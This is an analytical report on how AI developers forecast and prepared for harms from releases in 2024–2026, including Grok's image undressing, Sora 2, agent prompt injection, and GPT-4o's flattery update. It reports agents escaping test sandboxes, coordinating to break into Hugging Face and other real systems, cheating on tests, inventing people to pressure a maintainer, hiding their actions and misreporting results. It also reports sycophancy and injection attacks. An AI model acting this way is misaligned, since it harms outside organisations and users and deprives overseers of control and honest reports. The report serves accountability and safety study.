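| March 2025 | Users can ask the @Grok account to make images, which it posts in public threads |
| About April 2025 | @Grok can also edit images |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, preserves faces more accurately |
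| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures across X |

Within days of the button appearing, users were getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Some got past its filters with harmless-sounding words such as "floss". The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press reports gave a figure of 1.8 million for roughly the same period. The Commissioner did not endorse any figure, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made in its own app.

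#### What xAI had predicted

xAI had written down this kind of harm in a privacy impact assessment, a document that sets out how a product could harm people through the use of their personal information. It recognised that somebody could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. One of these was a limit on requests from people who had not logged in, so that an offender would usually have an account that xAI could close.

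That safeguard makes sense against a few determined offenders. According to the Commissioner, xAI never considered that many users might do the same thing at once. xAI therefore vastly underestimated the scale of the harm and prepared poorly for it.

xAI also misjudged the effect of publicity. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, reasoning that the account was only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The Commissioner agreed that @Grok processed no new kind of data, but pointed out that pictures made in the app stayed private unless the user shared a link, while @Grok posted its pictures in the thread for everyone to see. The victims could find themselves undressed underneath their own posts, and every such picture showed other users how to make one. X Corp., the sister company that runs the social network, had assessed only the Aurora model. It did not update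 its assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the release.

How much the button contributed to the harm is less clear than its timing suggests. It sent people to Grok's website, but the Commissioner found that the complaints were mainly about @Grok, which had been able to edit pictures since the spring. The button may have caused harm mostly by making millions of people aware of what Grok could do.

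#### The response

X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI stopped @Grok from producing sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and restricted its image tools to paying users. On 14 January it extended the deepfake block to the rest of Grok.

The January restrictions seem to have had a real effect. AI Forensics, a research group, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the 20,000 Grok images it collected from around the new year, compared with close to 10% of a sample from 13 and 14 January. X later told the Commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but did not say from what number. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting around the restrictions.

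The Commissioner concluded that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law and could probably have prevented the harm by building strong safeguards before launch. The Commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that its safeguards worked. They disagreed, arguing that users were mainly responsible for what they made and that a suspension was unwarranted after the new measures. The case was still unresolved when the Commissioner reported in June 2026.

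European regulators are asking more directly about foresight. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October. EU law also requires X to assess its service's risks every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports so far had mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect.

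Some of X's critics deny that it made a forecasting error. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI. They allege that it deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). No court has tested this claim yet. If it is true, the "low" rating was not an honest forecast, and a better method of predicting harm would have changed nothing. The Commissioner's evidence fits about equally well with a simpler explanation, that xAI treated each change as a small addition to something it had already approved. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which is consistent with either explanation.

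### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, on 30 September 2025. It was at least partly a new capability, although its name suggests an update to the Sora model that OpenAI had sold since December 2024. Sora 2 came in an app with a public feed and a feature called "cameo", which let users put themselves or consenting friends into videos. The release gave ordinary people an easy way to make a realistic clip of a particular person talking.

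OpenAI's system card named the two main harms that followed, misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent. At first, the company admitted users only by invitation. It blocked uploads of all videos and of photorealistic images of people, and it blocked depictions of public figures who had not agreed to appear. Every video carried a visible moving watermark and hidden data recording its origin.

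More than a million people downloaded the app in under five days. Many of them made videos of dead people, because OpenAI's block on public figures did not cover historical ones. Robin Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. In mid-October OpenAI suspended depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful clips, and said representatives of other recently deceased figures could ask for the same. The block also failed for some living people. The actor Bryan Cranston complained that users had generated his voice and likeness without permission, and OpenAI said it regretted this and strengthened its safeguards.

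The watermark was no more effective. The news site 404 Media reported that within about a week, websites were offering to remove it. Without it, a clip looked like any other video once posted elsewhere. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims, and it produced videos for 16. The test did not measure how many people believed them.

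OpenAI foresaw that people would misuse likenesses but misjudged who would be harmed. Its consent system was designed for living people who could record themselves and choose who might use their image, and it left out the dead and their families. OpenAI was only partly prepared, because several of the safeguards it had at launch failed within three weeks. Requiring invitations did little to limit the harm, because it controlled who could make a video but not who could watch it or appear in it.

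## AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by operating software itself. Coding agents write and run programs, while browser agents fill in forms, buy things and send messages. Anthropic's computer use, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, let a model use an ordinary computer with a cursor and keyboard, which is a new class of capability.

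### What changes when a model acts

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only after someone acts on it. An agent has permissions, such as access to a logged-in e-mail account, so its actions take effect immediately and in its user's name. Some are hard to undo. When OpenAI planned safeguards for Operator, it sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily a user could reverse them. For example, sending a large sum to the wrong person is more serious than buying the wrong shoes, and it may be permanent.

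An agent also has to read text that strangers wrote. The model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page together, and it may follow an instruction on the page as if the user had typed it. Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection. The attack can distort the answer of a chatbot without tools, and it can make an agent with access to a user's files send them to the attacker. Developers can't stop the attack by screening users' requests, because those requests are harmless.

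OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers three ways a task can go wrong: the user asks for something harmful, the model makes a harmful mistake, or a website is hostile. OpenAI kept these categories when it moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025.

### What the first agent cards forecast

Anthropic named prompt injection and deliberate misuse as risks when it released computer use, but didn't estimate how common either would be. *Developing a computer use model* argued that the tool mostly made a model's existing skills easier to apply, so the company's main concerns were present-day harms. Anthropic also said it released the tool early because later models might pose catastrophic risks, and it wanted to deal with the safety problems of computer use before then.

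Anthropic's most specific safeguards concerned the upcoming American elections. It monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media. It left some other precautions to developers, advising them to run the tool on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and keep a person involved (quoted in Willison, 2024).

OpenAI and xAI published more numbers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that combined Operator's browser with research tools, a terminal for running code and access to users' other accounts. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers a general model that customers could build into agents.

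| Release | What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Errors in 100 everyday tasks, without safeguards | 13, of which 5 were hard to reverse or possibly severe |
| Operator | Asking for confirmation when it should | 92% |
| Operator | Falling for hidden instructions in 31 test cases | 23%, against 62% without safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Resisting attempts to make it fetch private data and leak it | 67%, against 75% for the latest Operator |
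| Grok 4, August 2025 | Going along with malicious tasks as an agent | 14% |
| Grok 4 | Hostile tools or users taking control of it | 2% |

OpenAI's count of Operator's errors comes closest to a numerical forecast of harm. The five worst errors in 100 tasks included an e-mail sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which would leave roughly five serious errors in every 1,000 tasks. This figure is rough because five errors in 100 tasks is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and because OpenAI had to guess which tasks people would ask for.

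The injection figures are harder to forecast from, because OpenAI chose cases that earlier versions of the model had failed. OpenAI also built a separate monitor that pauses Operator when it detects a suspicious instruction. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attacks that testers had devised. The figure had been 79% after one testing session turned up new attacks, and OpenAI raised it by updating the monitor within a day. A criminal's new attack would presumably face a monitor that had not yet been updated to catch it.

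OpenAI warned that prompt injections could do more damage through ChatGPT agent than in earlier launches, because the agent had more tools at once. The model was also somewhat worse than the latest Operator at resisting attempts to extract private data, though better at ignoring irrelevant instructions. To compensate, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory, restricted the terminal's network access and paused the agent if a user looked away while it was in an e-mail or bank account.

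Grok 4 answered almost none of xAI's harmful questions as a chatbot, but complied with 14% of harmful tasks as an agent, even when nobody tried to trick it. The two tests differ, but the gap suggests that a model's refusals in conversation poorly predict what it will refuse to do as an agent. xAI still concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk of malicious use. It considered a basic refusal policy sufficient for hacking because models were much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack.

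OpenAI carried over GPT-4o's "Low" rating for cybersecurity risk to Operator. It reran only its tests for biological design tools and for a model's ability to acquire resources on its own, the two it thought computer use could plausibly affect. Operator did badly on both, partly because it kept misreading long strings of characters on the screen.

### Hidden instructions in practice

Researchers confirmed the forecast about prompt injection almost immediately. *ZombAIs* (Willison, 2024) described a demonstration published within three days of computer use's release. The researcher Johann Rehberger put a plain instruction on a web page, and Claude downloaded and ran a program that gave an outsider control of the machine. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* showed that an attacker could use the same kind of weakness to steal an Operator user's data. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt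 injection* described another attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing.

By December 2025, OpenAI no longer presented prompt injection as a problem it expected to eliminate. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thought some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist. The company was by then training models to attack its own browser agent so that it could find and fix weaknesses before criminals used them, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025).

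Later models have improved unevenly. Anthropic reported that, in its tests of agents, Claude Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in resisting prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. This matters for agents because they spend much of their time reading outside content.

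All three developers named this harm, and OpenAI predicted that it would get worse as agents gained tools. It is impossible to judge how well they foresaw its scale, because none of them said how many people would lose money or data, and the cases above are demonstrations by researchers rather than thefts. The developers were only partly prepared, because their safeguards at launch reduced the success rate of known attacks but left users exposed to new ones.

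### Mistakes and disobedience

OpenAI also foresaw Operator's ordinary mistakes and prepared for them well. It named such errors, estimated their frequency and built confirmations to catch them. Claude made a mistake of this kind while Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations of computer use, when it accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. OpenAI's estimate is hard to check against incident reports because they don't count the tasks that went well.

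Agents have since damaged data in ways that are harder to call mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went beyond what its user had authorised when it wiped the wrong virtual machines; it had not misread the screen. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a study of nearly 700 real cases, from October 2025 to March 2026, in which agents acted against direct orders. Reports rose fivefold over that period, though people were probably also using agents more and watching them more closely.

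Developers have found similar conduct inside their own companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* reports on METR's review of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what they had done.

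The Operator card was a poor forecast of this harm for agents in general. OpenAI named actions that go against the user's intent as a risk, but all its examples were slips, such as ordering the wrong food. Asking for confirmation works well against slips because the agent has no reason to avoid asking. It is a weaker defence against an agent that ignores instructions. However, OpenAI wrote the card for a clumsy model that could barely copy a password correctly. By July 2026, OpenAI was forecasting this behaviour in its coding agents.

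### Criminals and spies

Anthropic reported an extortion campaign in August 2025 and an espionage campaign in November 2025 in which people used coding agents to break into computer systems. The first report came ten months after the release of computer use.

Neither campaign closely matches the misuses Anthropic named in October 2024, which were spam, misinformation, fraud and election interference. By a strict standard, that announcement failed to foresee hacking, though this is a harsh judgment because Anthropic was writing about a tool for operating a screen and the campaigns relied on agents that write code. Still, Anthropic's most detailed preparations were for political misuse, as OpenAI's had been for GPT-3.

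xAI did name hacking by agents, and published its reassurance about the subject in the same month as Anthropic's report on extortion. The two companies were describing different models, so the report doesn't refute xAI's card. But a comparison with professionals is a weak basis for reassurance. An agent that hacks less well than a professional can still help somebody who can't hack at all, and many organisations are poorly protected.

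### The test incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that AI agents had attacked real outside systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had switched off some of the released products' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was giving AI agents a difficult test in a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in software that the sandbox relied on and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an AI agent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*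 (2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI had described a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to a public website.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that were supposed to work separately improvised a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided the work. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

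The agents kept going partly because OpenAI had given them tasks they could not solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, so the intrusion gained them nothing. They carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found the answer.

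METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, without payment. A reader of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could refuse future access to investigators whose findings it disliked.

#### Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had told its models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

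- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

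Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation in September, after a longer investigation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It also found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during a test in January 2026.

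OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also broken into a real website during tests built by Irregular. This again happened because the tests had an internet connection they should not have had and the fictional target had a real company's web address.

#### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, though it wrote that the margin between failure and success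 was sometimes narrow.

### What the published assessments had described

Testers had described most of the ability involved before these incidents came to light, in some cases only days earlier.

| 2026 | Published assessment or event |
|---|---|
| May | METR reports its 44 cases, some of which involve agents leaving sandboxes |
| 9 July | OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 treats the model as having "High" hacking capability |
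| 10–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating in tests tried to cheat |
| 24 July | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes AISI's judgement of what three Claude models can attack |
| 25–28 July | Agents in AISI's own test attack outside targets |

*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes AISI's judgement, published on 24 July, that Opus 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it had gained access to them. AISI considered Mythos 5 similarly capable, along with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations. AISI had already published much the same finding about Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its practice networks were easier targets than real ones. In Anthropic's incidents, the models used basic methods to gain access.

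The forecasts of how the models would behave were less accurate. AISI had warned that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, but cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was more accurate, predicting that agents running without permission could become substantially harder to stop within months.

Anthropic had described milder recklessness in earlier system cards, including a case in which Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. In the Opus 5 card, it reported that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies inside the company. The rate for Mythos 5 was similar. The chance of an attempt is higher over a whole task, because an agent may produce hundreds of replies in one task. If the rate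 were exactly 0.01% and each reply carried the same independent risk, a run of 1,000 replies would have about a 10% chance of including at least one attempt.

The developers and AISI foresaw the agents' ability but misjudged how they would behave. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what its agents did. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AISI's incident prompted more changes to Anthropic's report than anything else, including changes to its misalignment rating.

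All three organisations prepared poorly. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on this test. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup made its model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a similar exercise, which is some reassurance about the public product. Anthropic thought its network was closed and didn't check. AISI relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only afterwards.

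### Forecasting or acting on the forecast

OpenAI's main failure was not acting on what it knew. In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the software rebuilt and let the tests resume. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

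Anthropic has the best case for calling this a failure of forecasting, because it had tried to keep its models off the internet and its tests had not shown how far Mythos 5 would go. It may also be hard to forecast conduct better. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and a newer Mythos did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how well the result predicts their behaviour in the real world.

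AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had the information to do so, because it had measured the improvement itself. Knowing that the models could break into real networks gave all three organisations reason enough to check every connection before starting the tests and to have somebody watching while they ran. They didn't need to predict that an agent would impersonate people or steal test answers from another company.

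## Updates to existing models and products

Most of the new tools that OpenAI and its competitors released came with some written warning about what might go wrong, but routine updates often come with none. For those updates, we have to judge the developer's foresight by what it had already said about the model and which tests the new version had to pass. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 has the best evidence, because OpenAI published two accounts of the failure.

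### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. To build an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately, combines the promising ones and evaluates the result. For the April update, it combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data.

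The feedback change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

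An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.1 to 6.9. At 35%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.05 to 6.95, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

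According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

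### Why the checks missed it

The update went through the usual checks before launch, and none of them measured flattery.

| Check | What it measured | Result | Why it missed the flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored test questions | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No test tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | No reason to block the launch | The users at risk were not malicious |
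| Expert testers | Whether the model behaved as intended | Some felt it was slightly "off" | Nobody had asked them to look for flattery |
| A/B trial | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked the new version | Flattery can please the people it harms |

The A/B trial was a particularly poor check because OpenAI counted good ratings as evidence that the model was good, after rewarding the model in training for earning thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the trial.

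Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, and the developer tests it on 50,000 people. It will harm about five of them, far too few to noticeably change the average, and some of those five may rate the model highly. At the same rate, the update would harm 50,000 people among 500 million users.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom had a vague sense that something was wrong. OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B trials more weight than the testers' concerns, though that is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned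 out fine. If they had felt that way about most of those updates, their unease was weak evidence.

The lack of a test for sycophancy is easier to criticise. Staff could have given the model bad plans and counted how often it praised them, or asked the same question while voicing opposite opinions and checked whether the answer changed. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as mirroring.

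OpenAI had also described the mechanism in public. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes its December 2024 warning that training models to satisfy users could lead to "overly agreeable or inaccurate responses". The flattery counts as misjudged because OpenAI had named this kind of harm but expected the April update to be "fairly subtle". OpenAI was also unprepared at launch, and the update had weakened the only check on flattery. Its quick response limited the damage.

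OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce even subtle updates, to test some of them on volunteers first, and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also admitted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. An update that would only have annoyed users in 2024 could therefore harm them in 2025.

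### Emotional reliance

OpenAI had written about people becoming attached to GPT-4o in the model's system card, published in August 2024. During early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks seemed harmless but deserved further study. It suggested that people might come to need less human company, and that a model that remembered personal details could encourage dependence.

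The GPT-4o system card was mostly about the model's new ability to speak, and OpenAI expected a humanlike voice to make users more likely to become attached to the model. OpenAI listed six risks, including imitation of a user's voice and violent speech, with the safeguards it had built for each. It discussed emotional reliance outside this list, in a later section on effects on society, and said it intended to study the subject further.

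OpenAI created new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, including replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, when it updated GPT-5. It launched the update on 3 October 2025, almost 14 months after the GPT-4o card. By OpenAI's own scoring, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in about 50% of the test's difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and the October version did so in 97%. The large gain suggests that the problem was fairly easy to reduce, at least on the test, once OpenAI measured it.

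That October, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that a similar share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even with that spring's 500 million weekly users, each share would be about 750,000 people. But the estimates don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse, since people who are already lonely or in distress may be more likely to turn to it.

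In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that GPT-4o had fostered his dependence on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility. In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides, accused the company of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering.

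Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. The delusions that the AI Incident Database links to GPT-4o also came earlier, in March. If these claims are right, the version OpenAI later restored, or ones much like it, had already been harming people. Blaming the April update for all the harm would make the other versions look safer than they were.

OpenAI misjudged the risk that users would come to rely emotionally on ChatGPT. The GPT-4o system card named this risk eight months before the April 2025 update, but tied it mainly to voice, although users could also grow attached by typing. When OpenAI published the card, it had no safeguard aimed specifically at emotional reliance. Later tests don't show that the problem has been solved, since replies that encourage reliance became more common with GPT-5.4.

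### Grok's changed instructions

Grok's behaviour changed twice in 2025 without xAI retraining the model. The first change began on 14 May and lasted a few hours. Grok told users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of them, a baseball podcast, had asked for a player's statistics.

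xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions Grok follows on X, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did have a review process for such changes, but it said that the process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

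The second change came late on 7 July. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that xAI intended the update to make Grok act more human. Elon Musk first attributed the behavior to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

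xAI's fuller explanation was that the update had brought outdated code back into use for 16 hours. An old instruction told Grok to match the tone and context of posts on X, which it did even when the posts were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That may be true, but it made no difference to anyone who read the posts. It does mean that safety tests of the model alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

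The episode also affected xAI's next model, Grok 4, which was released that same week. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about "MechaHitler", and sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI then instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). xAI also added an instruction to base its answers on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

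xAI does not appear to have published a harm forecast for either change, so on the public record it missed both harms. The May grade is a little artificial, because a company can hardly forecast the effects of a change that it didn't know somebody was making. But the February incident had shown that one person could alter Grok's instructions, so xAI had good reason to strengthen its review process before May. Its preparation was poor both times.

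The approval requirement xAI promised after May can stop a rogue employee, but xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised. Before that update went live, xAI needed to run the new instructions on a varied sample of posts from X, including hateful ones, and read the replies. A far smaller test would probably have caught the May change, since Grok was bringing up South Africa in answer to questions about baseball.

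### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, in September 2024. When it released the full o1 that December, readers of the system card noticed that the new model often scored worse than the preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier version of o1, which followed instructions less well than the released version.

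thezvi considered this unacceptable, because the tests were supposed to show whether o1 had dangerous abilities before the public got it. A weaker version passing such a test says little about a stronger one. Roon replied to another critic that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to show off its abilities, and that OpenAI had to write these cards more often because progress was so fast. The first point helps the critics. A company advertising its product can afford to understate what it can do, but a company certifying its safety can't.

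Readers also couldn't tell which of the other results applied to the released model. The version that OpenAI tested had become noticeably easier to trick with one standard set of attacks, and it is unclear whether the final version fixed this. OpenAI rated o1 as a medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for hacking and acting autonomously. thezvi assumed that OpenAI had rerun the tests behind these ratings on the final version but found no statement confirming this, and OpenAI didn't substantively answer his questions before he published two days later.

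Outside testers had more worrying results. METR found that o1 could match people who had two hours for each task. It judged that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had trouble using the tools it was given. OpenAI described its own tests as a lower bound on the risk.

No known harm followed from the mismatch between the tested and released versions, so OpenAI can't be graded on foresight. It gets partial credit for preparation because it did test the model and had filters and monitoring, but the evidence it published didn't show that the released version was as safe as the one it tested. The same gap could affect any forecast about an update. A company that keeps training its model until launch day has to repeat its tests or explain why the last changes don't matter.

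### Updates without known harm

These cases are failures or disputes, and most updates attract much less attention. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025. If the flattering version was one of them, OpenAI did not withdraw the other four. One bad update in five is quite a high rate for a developer deciding how to use limited testing time, though the sample is tiny and excludes the many smaller updates.

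An update may also have no known harm because nobody looked for it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery during any of those updates, so it could have missed a milder increase. GPT-5.1 developed calculator hacking before OpenAI was tracking it. If the claims about GPT-4o in early 2025 are correct, some versions that seemed harmless caused serious harm. We can't credit OpenAI with foresight for the updates without known harm unless we have evidence of what it expected from each one, and their good outcomes are weak evidence of whether its safeguards were working.

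Developers also use updates to fix problems. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5 better at handling emotional reliance. Delaying that update for months of extra testing would have kept users on the worse version during that time.

### The update that testing stopped

Testing can also prevent a bad update from reaching the public, as it did in September 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. It planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which could finish more difficult tasks without human help, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the new model.

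*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

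In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to let deception and other bad behaviour block a launch, and in this case it kept that promise by holding back a major release. By then it had more reason to look for such behaviour, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI had also introduced a test of alignment (how well a model sticks to what people want it to do) that could block even internal use. The tests compared the new model with its predecessor on faults that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI had made no such comparison for the flattery update.

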